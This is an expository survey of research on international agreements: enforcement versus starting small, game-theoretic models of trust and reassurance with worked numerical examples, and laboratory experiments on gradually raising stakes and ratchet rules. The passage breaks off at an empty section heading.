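*International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) shows how surprising the result was. About 0.4 per cent of a tanker's cargo stays in its tanks after unloading, which for an average ship was some 400 tons of oil per voyage. Crews used to wash it into the sea. The later discharge limits would have stopped almost all of this pollution if tankers had obeyed them, and careful procedures could even save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. The oil companies preferred these limits to compulsory equipment. Separate ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no benefit to the owner.

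Downs and colleagues report that tanker discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit before 1978, whereas owners complied almost perfectly with the equipment rule. On costs alone, one would expect tankers to obey the discharge limits and owners to avoid the equipment rule.

They attribute much of the difference to penalties. Port authorities could detain a tanker that lacked the required certificate or bar it from the port. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine for a discharge. They accept that easier inspection was critical, but doubt it would have been enough without the power to detain ships.

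Mitchell's explanation doesn't fully support either school. *Regime Design Matters* compares the two rules because they applied to the same countries over the same period and both gave owners strong economic reasons to break them. The design of the rules therefore probably explains the difference in compliance. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) says the successful rules "coerced compliance by preventing most violations". An owner could break the discharge limits on any voyage, unseen and at no extra cost. To break the equipment rule, the owner had to order a ship without the tanks and then sail it into ports where any inspector could see that they were missing.

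The case shows that a costly rule can hold when enforcement is strong, but not whether inspection or detention mattered more, because the equipment rule made violations both easier to find and more expensive. Mitchell writes that shipping states agreed to the stricter rule largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. This suggests that they were not persuaded mainly by experience.

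### Trade and European integration

Downs and colleagues found depth increasing steadily in two areas, trade and European integration, and enforcement increased in both. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had a slow dispute procedure that the losing government could block, and members used formal sanctions only once in its history. Violations were common. The United States restricted sugar imports, Japan restricted beef and citrus, and the European Community subsidised its oilseed producers. Governments mostly knew what the rules required, but broke them because industries at home wanted protection.

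Downs and his co-author David Rocke suggest that politicians kept GATT's penalties weak on purpose. Free trade usually served them well, but in a recession the pressure to protect an industry could become overwhelming, and no one could predict when. Politicians therefore wanted penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough that they could still break the rules in an emergency. On this account, governments choose how an agreement is enforced, and those that expect to want an escape will resist stronger enforcement.

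The United States often acted outside the formal procedure. Between 1974 and 1994, it imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT. Some trade scholars credit this pressure with persuading other governments to accept the WTO's automatic procedures, which also set deadlines for rulings. The same round of negotiations removed many of the worst remaining trade barriers. Downs and colleagues conclude from its history that governments would not have accepted such demanding commitments without better protection against cheating. When European governments deepened their union in the Maastricht Treaty, they gave the European Court of Justice more power to monitor and punish breaches. European law also increasingly became part of each member state's law.

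These histories fit the enforcement view well, but they also fit a more gradual explanation. Before the WTO, GATT members had spent decades lowering tariffs in successive rounds of negotiation. Downs and colleagues themselves consider those rounds far more successful than the dispute panels at preventing repeat disputes and extending the agreement. Much of the deepening therefore took place while formal penalties were weak. The experience may also have helped make governments willing to accept stronger ones.

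They could reply that informal threats provided enforcement all along. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if an unspoken expectation of retaliation counts as enforcement, one can credit almost any deep and lasting agreement to it. They apply the idea even to the shallow treaties on Antarctica and outer space, suggesting that each superpower expected the other to retaliate if it openly broke one. Downs acknowledges that the theory is difficult to test because it allows for so many kinds of enforcement.

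### What can move the ceiling

Downs and colleagues write that cooperation on arms, trade and the environment may well begin with shallow agreements that need little enforcement, and they do not claim that such a start is a mistake. But they expect further progress to depend on agreements that members would gain a lot by breaking, and they found very little evidence that such agreements can succeed without stronger penalties. They warn that techniques that work for bank transfers may not work for new rules on intellectual property.

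They also don't think that penalties explain most cooperation. They say that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation and compliance than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. In the model, such changes move the ceiling on an agreement's depth by altering what states gain from the treaty or from cheating. Hale describes one such change, in which early action lowers the cost of clean energy.

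The depth of agreement that incentives allow can also decrease. Downs and colleagues thought agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons were showing signs of strain because such weapons had become relatively cheaper to acquire. If a government signs a modest agreement and waits for conditions to improve, the temptation to cheat may therefore grow in the meantime.

They concentrate on enforcement because policymakers know roughly how to design a penalty but know much less about how to change another country's ideas or the relative price of a weapon. This is a sensible reason to study penalties, but it doesn't show that penalties are the main cause of deeper cooperation. The optimistic view could still be right if its supporters can show how a weak agreement changes ideas or costs.

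### Starting deep with a few states

If some states will not accept strict rules or strong penalties, the others can go ahead without those states. In the 1996 article, Downs and colleagues suggest limiting membership to states that will not need to break the rules very often. The members lose whatever the excluded states would have contributed, but they can set and enforce a higher standard among themselves. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom develop this into a strategy of admitting new members one after another according to their preferences, which amounts to sequential widening.

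In a hypothetical case, five states each emit 100 units of a pollutant. Three of them would accept a 40 per cent cut, but the other two would accept only 10 per cent. If all five must agree, they settle on 10 per cent and cut emissions by 50 units in total. If the three willing states go ahead alone, they cut emissions by 120 units.

The order of joining also affects how the agreement can change later. Suppose members can change it only by unanimous vote. If all five states join at the start, the two reluctant ones can block any deeper cut. If the three willing states start first, the same rule protects their 40 per cent cut, because latecomers must accept it or stay out unless the founders agree to weaken it.

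But suppose the two reluctant states emit 1,000 units each. A 10 per cent cut by all five would then remove 230 units, nearly twice as much as the three willing states could remove alone. The smaller agreement would require deeper cuts but reduce total emissions by less, at least until one of the large polluters joined.

Downs therefore argues that starting with a small, deep agreement is better if it will gain members faster than a broad, shallow one would gain depth. This depends on how many states refuse to join at first, how much deeper the small agreement is, and whether the outsiders are likely to change their positions. Falling costs or pressure from member states might lead them to join later. Downs's data on environmental agreements favour sequential widening, but he calls his measure of depth crude.

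The strategy fails if outside governments never join. They may resent an institution they had no part in designing, as supporters of the transformational view predict, or prefer to benefit from other countries' efforts without contributing. Attracting members can also cause problems. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* raises the possibility that an institution becomes less able to promote cooperation as its membership grows, and examines GATT and the WTO, where members decide by consensus. Founders who admit reluctant states and give them a veto may keep the depth they have already reached but find it hard to add more.

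Sequential widening also fails when the small group gains little by acting alone. Downs thinks the landmine treaty avoids this problem, even though several major military powers have not joined, because many of the countries that were ready to sign had serious problems with mines. Cambodia alone was thought to have more than ten million mines. By contrast, a ban on female genital cutting agreed only among European states would accomplish very little, since the practice is mostly found elsewhere. Downs expects the same difficulty in parts of security policy, where the states that refuse to join may be the ones whose behaviour matters most. In such cases he recommends including every state, or initially leaving out at most a handful of difficult ones.

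## Formal models of starting small

In the tariff model that limits how deep an agreement can go, each state knows exactly what the other would gain by cheating. Governments are often less certain, and may not know whether a rival values a long relationship or is waiting to exploit it. Starting small is a remedy for this kind of mistrust, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, define as uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. They distinguish it from misperception, which is imperfect observation of the adversary's actions.

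In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), the economist Joel Watson models a long-term partnership in which neither partner knows whether the other is reliable. They jointly set the stakes, and each decides alone whether to cooperate or betray. Watson studies an equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither partner would gain by changing alone) in which the stakes start low. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), Watson looks for the equilibria that serve the partners best and finds that these also generally start with low stakes that grow over time. Unreliable partners soon reveal themselves, and reliable ones can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first.

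Low stakes make the first step less risky, because a betrayal would do the victim little harm. An unreliable partner can betray now for a small gain or wait to betray for a larger one. If the stakes grow slowly enough, the partner does better to betray early.

### A worked example

The numbers here are an invented illustration. State A is reliable and is deciding whether to cooperate with State B, which may not be.

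- Each round of cooperation pays each side the stake.
- If B betrays A, A loses 20 times the stake, B gains 3 times the stake, and cooperation ends.
- A reliable state has a discount factor of 0.9, and an unreliable one has a discount factor of 0.5.

The two types of partner differ only in patience. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2014) studies the same kind of uncertainty in a repeated game where neither player knows how much the other cares about the future.

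Suppose the stake is 1 in every round. For a reliable state, endless cooperation is worth 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), compared with 3 for a betrayal, so it keeps its word. For an unreliable state, endless cooperation is worth only 2 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on), so it betrays at once. If A starts at full stakes, it gains 10 with a reliable partner and loses 20 with an unreliable one. Starting this way is worthwhile only if B is more than two-thirds likely to be reliable.

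Now suppose they start at a stake of 0.1. An unreliable B can betray immediately and gain 0.3. If it waits one round, it receives 0.1 now and 3 times the next stake later, which it values at half. With a next stake of 0.133, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, exactly as much as betraying now. With a higher next stake, B waits. Everything in the example is proportional to the stake, so the same limit applies in each round. If the stakes rise at a steady rate, B betrays at once only if they rise by no more than a third per round. (At exactly a third it is indifferent, and the example assumes that it betrays.)

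At that rate, the stakes rise eight times, from 0.1 to 0.13, 0.18, 0.24, 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and finally 0.999, which is effectively 1. With a reliable partner, the first eight rounds are worth about 1.65 to A at the outset, and the later rounds at full stakes add about 4.30, for a total of 5.95. With an unreliable partner, A loses 2 in the first round and stops.

| A's plan | Payoff if B is reliable | Payoff if B is unreliable | Worthwhile if the probability that B is reliable is above |
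|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 1 | 10 | −20 | 0.67 |
| Start at 0.1 and rise by a third per round | 5.95 | −2 | 0.25 |
| One round at 0.1, then jump to 1 | 9.1 | −17.9 | 0.66 |

The slow path makes cooperation worthwhile at much lower levels of trust. A loses about 4 in delayed benefits if B is reliable, but avoids losing 18 if B is not. When A is more than about 82 per cent sure that B is reliable, the expected loss from delay exceeds the expected benefit of protection, so starting at full stakes is better.

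The jump in the last row gives A almost no protection. An unreliable B could gain 0.3 by betraying in the trial round, but it gains 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6 by cooperating in the trial and then betraying at full stakes. It therefore cooperates in the trial, just as a reliable partner would, and A learns nothing about B before the full-stakes round. Cooperation at low stakes is informative only if an unreliable partner would have betrayed at those stakes.

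A longer trial could work. If A held the stakes at 0.1 for five rounds before raising them to 1, an unreliable B would find the wait too long and betray in the first round, and A would do slightly better than on the gradual path. But if B were reliable at first and a less patient government took over in the third round, that government would wait out the three remaining trial rounds and betray A at full stakes. On the gradual path, it would betray immediately, when the stake was only 0.18.

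A can also start lower, at a stake of 0.01. The climb to full stakes then takes sixteen rises, and the plan is worthwhile if the probability that B is reliable is above about 0.07. As the starting stake gets smaller still, the required probability falls towards zero. In this sense, Watson's reliable partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are. But starting lower means taking longer to reach full stakes, so with a reliable partner, the plan that starts at 0.01 is worth only 2.7, compared with 10 for starting at full stakes.

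### The temptation to speed up

On the gradual path, A knows after one round without cheating that B is reliable. Both would then gain by moving straight to full stakes. But if an unreliable B expects this, the plan is equivalent to the jump in the last row of the table, and B will behave well in the first round. The schedule therefore exposes cheats only if the partners can commit to following it even after B appears reliable.

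Watson's two papers differ on how quickly unreliable partners reveal themselves. In the best equilibria of the 2002 paper, they do so quickly. In the 1999 paper, Watson requires a plan that holds even when the partners can renegotiate it later. Partners still start small, but the unreliable ones are revealed more slowly. For governments, this is a reason to write the pace of deepening into the first agreement, and to be wary of large new commitments after one or two good years.

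### Reassurance between rival states

Watson's models are about partnerships in general. The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to hostile states in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Kydd mainly shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states. He uses the model to discuss how the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

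*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out the model with simple payoffs and also tests it in a laboratory. A benign state would rather return cooperation than exploit it, while a hostile state prefers to exploit it. Each state knows its own type but not the other's.

| | Other state cooperates | Other state defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign state cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
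| **Benign state defects** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hostile state cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Hostile state defects** | 2 | 0 |

Two benign states would each cooperate if sure that the other would, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may still defect out of fear. In Kydd's model, two states interact twice, and the stakes in the first round can be larger or smaller than those in the second. If the first-round stakes are right, benign states cooperate in that round and hostile ones do not, so each state knows by the second round whether the other is benign or hostile.

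Take two states that each see a one-in-three chance that the other is benign. With these payoffs, the right range for the first stakes can be worked out from each type's choice:

1. By cooperating in the first round, a hostile state gives up 1 times the first-round weight, whatever the other does. In return, it has a one-in-three chance of fooling a benign state in the second round and gaining 2, which is worth two-thirds on average. It will not bother to pretend if the first round counts for at least two-thirds as much as the second.
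2. By cooperating in the first round, a benign state gains 1 if the other is benign and loses 1 if it is hostile. With trust at one in three, that is an average loss of one-third times the first-round weight. In return, it has a one-in-three chance of reaching mutual cooperation worth 2 in the second round. It will take the risk if the first round counts for no more than twice as much as the second.

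The first round must therefore matter between two-thirds as much and twice as much as the second. If it matters less, hostile states will sometimes cooperate to lull the other side, and if it matters more, even benign states will not dare to start cooperating.

This is Kydd's reply to offensive realists, scholars who hold that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and so must assume the worst. They argue that a friendly gesture either carries so little risk that a hostile state would make it too or so much that a benign state would not. Kydd shows that there is always a level of risk in between that benign states will accept and hostile ones will not, because both types lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only the hostile type passes up a gain when it cooperates.

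As in Watson's models, states that trust each other less must start with smaller stakes. The range of acceptable first stakes also narrows. If each state sees only a one-in-ten chance that the other is benign, the same calculation gives a first round worth between 20 and 25 per cent of the second. To stay within that range, governments would have to judge both the stakes and each other's fears quite precisely, and negotiators can seldom choose an issue's importance so exactly.

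A first agreement can be too shallow to build trust. If it requires only what states would have done anyway, a hostile state loses nothing by signing and complying, so other states can't infer from its compliance how it would behave under a deeper agreement. To build trust, the first agreement must be deep enough that an untrustworthy state would lose something by complying.

These models also assume that each side sees correctly what the other did. Acemoglu and Wolitzky examine what happens when a peaceful act can look hostile. Kydd had modeled states that meet once and concluded that conflicts between two states that both want peace should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this need not hold when states meet repeatedly, even if misreadings become very rare. If both sides know that a misreading has occurred, they eventually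 return to cooperation. If one side doesn't know how the other read its act, the two can become trapped in conflict. An agreement that gives both governments the same inspection results could therefore help, even if it limits very little.

### Doubt about a partner and a known temptation

Starting small deals with doubt about a partner. It doesn't remove an incentive to cheat that everyone already knows about.

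Suppose A in the worked example knows that B's discount factor is 0.5. Starting with stakes of 0.1 instead of 1 cuts A's loss from 20 to 2, but B still betrays A, and A learns nothing new. Stakes that rise by more than a third per round would persuade B to wait, but they cannot rise forever, and B will betray A when they level off.

At constant stakes, B gains 3 times the stake by betraying and 2 times the stake by cooperating forever. A penalty larger than the stake would therefore make cooperation the better choice for B, whether or not A trusts B. The enforcement school recommends such penalties. They can make a partner like B cooperate, while a trial period can only reveal that B would betray.

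The two problems can also occur together. In the worked example, the gain from cheating is always 3 times the stake, so a partner that is reliable at a stake of 0.1 is also reliable at 1. In the tariff model, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the agreement deepens. Suppose the gain from cheating is 3 times the stake at 0.1 but 12 times the stake at 1. Even a patient partner, for which endless cooperation is worth 10 times the stake, would sincerely keep its promises at 0.1 but cheat at 1, so its early compliance would be a poor guide to its later behavior.

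A partner's ability is easier to test than its intentions. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson 1999) describes firms in rich countries that place a trial order with a supplier in a poorer country to find out what it can do. A supplier that lacks the skill cannot choose to do well on a small order and fail on a bigger one, so even one small trial is informative if it requires the same skill. This fits the managerial school's view of treaties, which holds that governments mostly break promises because they lack inspectors or money. If that is right, a modest agreement will show which governments need help. If governments instead break promises because it pays, a modest agreement will expose those that lack capacity but not those that comply now and plan to cheat on a larger agreement later.

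A first agreement can still reduce a known temptation to cheat if it changes what states gain by cheating. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) analyses climate agreements in which countries both emit greenhouse gases and invest in clean technology. A country with plenty of renewable energy has less to gain by breaking its emission limit. When compliance is hard to secure, the best agreement that countries will keep without outside enforcement may therefore require more investment than would otherwise be ideal. An agreement on technology could thus prepare for a stricter one on emissions without either side having to learn anything about the other.

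### Bargaining over the first deal

The partners in Watson's models set their stakes jointly. Fearon's model adds the bargaining that comes before enforcement. In it, two states prefer different deals, and each holds out hoping the other will concede, while both go without the benefits of cooperation.

Patient states hold out for longer, partly because they lose little by conceding tomorrow instead of today. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more to a state than the worse one, and both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they have about a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. Under Fearon's formula, halving the discount rate doubles the average wait, so at 5 per cent the average is two years, and the chance of agreement within the first year falls to 39 per cent. At 1 per cent,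 the average wait is ten years.

These delays are not inevitable, since the model also has equilibria in which states agree sooner. It also allows only two possible deals, while real negotiators can compromise between them. Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer about whether patience still causes delay when they can. Still, the model suggests a difficulty for starting small, because patient states, which are the reliable partners in the worked example, may also take longest to agree on where to start.

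In Fearon's model, states settle faster if they expect the gains from cooperation to last only a limited time. A first agreement might therefore be quicker to conclude if it has an expiry date or clearly sets no precedent. In Harstad's model, however, short agreements can discourage investment in clean energy. A country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a tighter limit in the next round of talks. Countries that foresee this invest less beforehand, and in some cases a series of short agreements leaves everyone worse off than no agreement at all. Governments that plan to deepen an agreement through repeated renegotiation may therefore get less of the investment that would make deepening easier.

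A quick first agreement is not necessarily a good sign. If governments think no deal on offer could be enforced, they have no reason to hold out for better terms, because they can concede on paper and ignore the result. Fearon expects vague commitments in such cases, sometimes as a framework for further talks, or no bargaining at all. Governments might also discuss how to make monitoring and enforcement possible, which would address the obstacle. A shallow agreement is more promising if it includes that work than if it only postpones the dispute.

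### Success after a run of failures

*Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) models a different route from weak agreements to strong ones. In the model, countries cannot make long-term commitments or use sanctions. In each period, any country can reopen the existing agreement, which dissolves it and starts a new round of talks. Nobody knows beforehand which countries will join the next agreement. If countries are patient, they can reach an effective agreement after a series of short-lived, ineffective ones.

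This example applies one of the paper's simple payoff rules to invented numbers. Suppose there are ten countries, and cutting pollution costs a country 1 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. A country acting alone will not cut, because it would pay 1 to gain 0.4. If three countries cut together, each receives 1.2 and pays 1, for a net gain of 0.2. The seven outsiders gain 1.2 each and pay nothing, and none of them wants to join. If one of the three members left, the other two would no longer find cutting worthwhile, so all three stay as long as this is the only agreement on offer.

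When the talks can be reopened, the three members have a reason to end their agreement. Each gains only 0.2 under it, and in a new round each would probably be an outsider. At worst, it would be in another weak agreement for one period. Members of a six-country agreement gain 1.4 each, which may be enough to make them stay.

Whether the six-country agreement can form and last depends on what countries expect from new talks. With a discount factor of 0.9, they must put the chance of reaching such an agreement in any given round at between about 1 and 8 per cent. If they thought success more likely, a country about to become the sixth member would prefer to stay out, benefit from the others' cuts for one period and then negotiate again. If they thought it less likely, they would settle for an agreement among five. Any of the six could then leave and benefit permanently from the cuts of the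 rest, so the larger agreement would never hold. Karp and Sakamoto call the necessary attitude "sober optimism", a belief that success is possible but hard to achieve. In this example, if countries were more optimistic, only a larger agreement could last, because its members would have more to lose by leaving.

In Karp and Sakamoto's model, members reach a strong agreement because they are willing to abandon weak ones, and they would never reach it if they became content with a weak one. Members do not learn about each other or build institutions along the way. Karp and Sakamoto also assume that abandoning an agreement does not change the chance of success in the next round, because the effect could plausibly go either way. In Watson's model, by contrast, partners succeed by keeping their first agreement and building on it.

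The comparison is limited because Karp and Sakamoto's weak agreements have few members, who cut pollution as far as their joint interest requires while everyone else stays out. A broad agreement that requires little of its members could be harder to scrap, because they would have little reason to reopen it.

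## Laboratory experiments on raising the stakes gradually

Watson's theory predicts that wary partners can cooperate if they start with low stakes and raise them slowly. Economists have tested this and related ideas on paid volunteers, mostly students. They assign people at random to different versions of a game, so any large difference in behaviour between the versions probably comes from the rules. Small steps helped in some games and did harm in others, depending largely on whether players could gain by cheating or were only unsure of each other.

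### When nobody gains by cheating

In 2010, economists ran a coordination experiment with 256 people at Renmin University of China in Beijing. Participants played in groups of four. In each of twelve periods, every player received 20 points and decided whether to put a fixed stake into a group project. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their stakes. A player who expected the other three to contribute did best by contributing too, so the only reason to hold back was doubt that the others would contribute.

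The economists compared three ways of reaching a top stake of 14 points (12 in two of the 18 sessions), with 18 groups in each. Players knew the current stake but not later ones. After each period, they learned only whether all four group members had contributed.

| Stakes in periods 1 to 6 | Stake in periods 7 to 12 | Groups that succeeded in period 7 | Groups that succeeded in period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
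| 14 throughout | 14 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 throughout | 14 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Rising from 2 to 12 in steps of 2 | 14 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

Raising the stakes slowly clearly worked better than starting with high stakes. Its advantage over raising them suddenly was less certain, because a difference that large across the last six periods would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

Whatever the stake, a player risked losing it for the chance to gain the same amount. Contributing was therefore worthwhile, on average, if there was at least a 50 per cent chance that the other three would all contribute. Yet in the first period, more than 90 per cent of players contributed when the stake was 2, compared with only about 60 per cent when it was 14. If each of four players independently has a 60 per cent chance of contributing, all four will do so only about 13 per cent of the time.

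After a failure, fewer than 20 per cent of groups succeeded in the next period, and often none did, so starting too ambitiously did lasting damage. Governments might recover more easily because, unlike these players, they can usually find out who held back.

Fewer than half of the groups that had succeeded at a stake of 2 succeeded again when it jumped to 14, whereas groups on the slow path succeeded after each small rise more than 90 per cent of the time. The jump seems to have failed because players could infer little from success at 2 about what the others would do at 14, and one nervous member was enough to make a group fail. In the worked example of the previous section, a jump fails for a different reason: an unreliable partner behaves well during the trial and cheats afterwards, whereas the players in Beijing had no reason to pretend.

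The economists then shuffled all the players into new groups, which played eight more periods at the full stake. In the first period, 86.1 per cent of those who had experienced the slow rise contributed, compared with 73.9 per cent of the others. The difference disappeared by the next period, once the players from the slow-rise groups found that their new partners did not always contribute. Their confidence evidently depended on the people they had played with. This is weak evidence against the idea that modest cooperation creates a general habit of cooperating, because the players had only minutes to form one.

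### Small steps when cheating pays

In the other experiments described here, players could earn more by letting their partners down. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had each pair play a prisoner's dilemma twice. In each round, a player either takes a set number of tokens or gives the partner three times as many. In a round worth 4 tokens, each player earns 12 if both give and 4 if both take. If one takes while the other gives, the taker earns 16 and the giver nothing. The two rounds are worth 10 tokens in total, so a smaller first round means a larger second one.

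In an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson, a computer divided the tokens between the rounds at random. Over 1,100 games, pairs earned most when about a third of the stakes were in the first round, although cooperation in the larger second round was still low. In the new experiment, 66 participants proposed their own divisions and the computer used one proposal from each pair. The best division was almost the same as in the earlier experiment, and players moved towards it with practice. In the 20-game sessions, the share of players who favoured a smaller first round rose from 36 per cent in the first six games to 54 per cent in the last six.

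*Starting Small* (2016), an earlier version of Andreoni and colleagues' paper, explains why the first round should not be too small. As in Kydd's model, cooperation reveals nothing if a cheat gives up almost nothing by cooperating. The temptation to cheat in the second round also grows with its stakes. The best first round in these experiments was worth about half as much as the second, which supports a modest first step but not a token one.

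Over the last ten games, pairs who chose the division themselves also earned about 10 per cent more than pairs whose division the computer had picked, partly because the computer often picked poor divisions. But when the two rounds were roughly equal in size, pairs who had chosen the division still earned 19 per cent more. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that proposing a balanced division signals a willingness to cooperate. Cooperative people may also be more likely to propose one, so it is unclear how much of the 19 per cent difference comes from choosing the division and how much from the kind of person who chooses it.

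The strongest support for small steps comes from a climate experiment. In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) put 368 people into 92 groups of four. In each of five rounds, every player had 100 units and could give any number to a common fund. Each unit given returned 0.5 to every member of the group, so the giver lost 0.5 overall and the group received 2. A selfish player would therefore give nothing, although the group did best if everyone gave everything.

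Some groups made one decision per round. Others made five, adding to the fund in instalments that they could not take back. Players who decided once gave 31.5 units per round on average, and players who decided five times gave 59.5. Gallier and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety of giving in instalments. With one decision, someone willing to give 50 if the others do the same must risk all 50 at once. With five, they can give 10, see what the others gave, and stop if the others gave nothing.

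This result concerns steps within a single deal. The players had the same 100 units to contribute whether they made one decision or five, and the instalments followed each other within minutes. The result supports dividing a commitment into stages that governments can verify one at a time. The experiment did not test a long wait between a weak treaty and a strong one.

Earlier evidence was less clear. Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues (2008), in *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*, had one player make a series of growing investments in another. They compared this with a single investment, a series that had to shrink, and a series that the investor could vary freely. Repeated investments generally produced more cooperation than a single one, but the results were otherwise mixed. When investors could choose, they seemed to prefer to build trust gradually, but this preference doesn't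 show that gradual investment worked better.

### When caution costs more than it saves

People who start small lose less if they are cheated, but they give up some of the benefits of cooperation while they test each other. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, tested whether the protection outweighs the lost benefits. Their 684 students played a repeated game in which a sender decides whether to trust a receiver, who then either returns the trust or cheats. Senders in the gradual version could choose low, medium or high trust, or none, while those in the all-or-nothing version could choose only high trust or none. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance that the game would continue, so it lasted four rounds on average.

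Senders did not know what type of receiver they faced. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust. The others were mostly students, who could earn more by cheating when trust was high but sometimes returned it anyway.

Whether gradual trust should help depends on how risky it is to trust outright. In the basic game, this works out as follows:

1. A sender who never trusts earns 24 per round, or 96 over an average game.
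2. A sender who places high trust in a reliable receiver earns 56 per round, or 224 over an average game.
3. A sender who places high trust in a cheat earns nothing in the first round, then stops trusting and earns 72 on average from the remaining rounds.
4. Trusting outright therefore risks a loss of 24 for a possible gain of 128. It pays if the chance of meeting a reliable receiver is above about 16 per cent.

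Below that threshold, senders with only two options should refuse to trust, and both sides lose the benefits of trust. Adding a low-trust option lets them begin. Above the threshold, senders should trust even without a low-trust option. If they have one, many will use it to protect themselves, which can be sensible for them but reduces what the pair earns together while the testing lasts.

Because the computer already provided a 12.5 per cent chance of a reliable partner, only about 4 per cent of the students had to be trustworthy for outright trust to be profitable in the basic game. Kartal and colleagues raised this required share in three other versions. The table shows joint earnings as a percentage of the possible gain, where 0 means the sender never trusts and 100 means the sender always places high trust and the receiver always returns it.

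| Version of the game | Students who must be trustworthy for outright trust to pay | Joint gain with gradual trust | Joint gain with all-or-nothing trust | Effect of gradual trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 4% | 33 | 46 | Harmful |
| Betrayal costs the sender more | 15% | 27 | 31 | No clear difference |
| Returned trust earns the sender less | 24% | 38 | 38 | No clear difference |
| Returned trust earns the sender less, and three receivers in eight are computers that always cheat | 42% | 13 | 1 | Helpful |

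Gradual trust raised joint earnings only in the last version, where most senders in the all-or-nothing game refused to trust at all. Even there, pairs with the gradual option achieved only 13 per cent of the possible gain. The option mainly prevented losses. Senders who had it earned about as much as if they had never trusted anyone, while senders who had only the all-or-nothing choice earned less than that on average.

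Clumsy play did not cause the poor results. Senders' most common strategies were the cautious ones that theory recommends, and these earned them the most within the gradual game. But students returned high trust more often in the all-or-nothing game. Kartal and colleagues suggest that being tested may lead people to think that cheating is normal, or make them think harder about what they can gain by it.

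Friendly governments could therefore waste time and perhaps goodwill on a long trial phase, but such a phase could be the only way to begin when governments have good reason to doubt each other. Kartal and colleagues could calculate the threshold, but real negotiators may not know which side of it they are on.

### When generosity raises the next demand

Under the Paris Agreement, each new national pledge is supposed to go further than the last. The rule is meant to raise ambition over time, but it also gives a country a reason to begin with a low pledge. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

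Gallier and Sturm (2021), in *The ratchet effect in social dilemmas*, compared three versions of a game in which players contribute to a common fund over several periods. In one version, players chose freely each period. In another, they could not contribute less than in the previous period, and in the strictest version they had to contribute more each period. Players under either rule began with much lower contributions than those who chose freely. Their contributions grew, but not enough to make up for the low start, so the rules reduced the total. Standard theory predicts the same total in all three versions if players care only about money. Gallier and Sturm attribute the reduction to fear of exploitation, because a player who began generously could not cut back if others gave little.

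In the experiment by Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, a similar rule prevented some groups from contributing less in one round than in the round before. The rule did not increase cooperation, but making five decisions per round instead of one still helped groups that had the rule.

Some companies behave in the same way. Gallier and Sturm cite a study of Japanese television makers by Amano and Ohashi. The regulator required every television sold in a future year to be at least as energy-efficient as the best model on sale in a base year, so manufacturers held back the efficiency of their televisions. These firms had a lot of money at stake, so the effect is not limited to students.

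A ban on backing out can nevertheless help within a single deal. Gallier and Sturm describe two earlier experiments, by Dorsey in 1992 and by Kurzban and others in 2001, in which players could revise their pledges continuously until a period ended. Contributions were higher when players could only raise their pledges. Each period began afresh, so a generous pledge never became a minimum for the next period. Players could also watch the others' pledges rise before adding to their own.

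In Beijing, by contrast, cooperation survived as the stakes rose from period to period. But the economists set the increases, which were the same for everyone and did not depend on how generous any player had been. This suggests that governments would do better to agree on a common schedule of increases than to make each country's last offer the minimum for its next. Unlike the Beijing players, however, governments would know the schedule in advance. Harstad's model gives a reason to think this matters, because countries in it invest less in clean energy when they expect that investing will bring them tighter limits.

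A binding minimum can also make a ratchet work better. In *Collective Minimum Contributions to Counteract the Ratchet Effect*, Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) added a minimum contribution to a game with a ratchet rule. Cooperation improved when the minimum was binding. When it was voluntary, some players fell short of it, and even initially cooperative players responded by giving less. The enforcement school would expect this result, which also suggests that missed voluntary targets can discourage members who were willing to do their part.

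Changing incentives gradually can also work less well than changing them quickly. In *How to subsidize contributions to public goods*, Offerman and van der Veen (2015) paid players a subsidy for contributing and varied how fast it grew. When the subsidy rose to a substantial level, a quick increase had a strong effect on contributions and a gradual one had only a modest effect. When it rose to an intermediate level, the effect was modest at either speed. Perhaps people are more likely to reconsider what they are doing when a change is sudden. If governments react similarly, they might raise an agreement's demands in steps but introduce the supporting payments or penalties all at once.

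### Pledges that others can grade or reject

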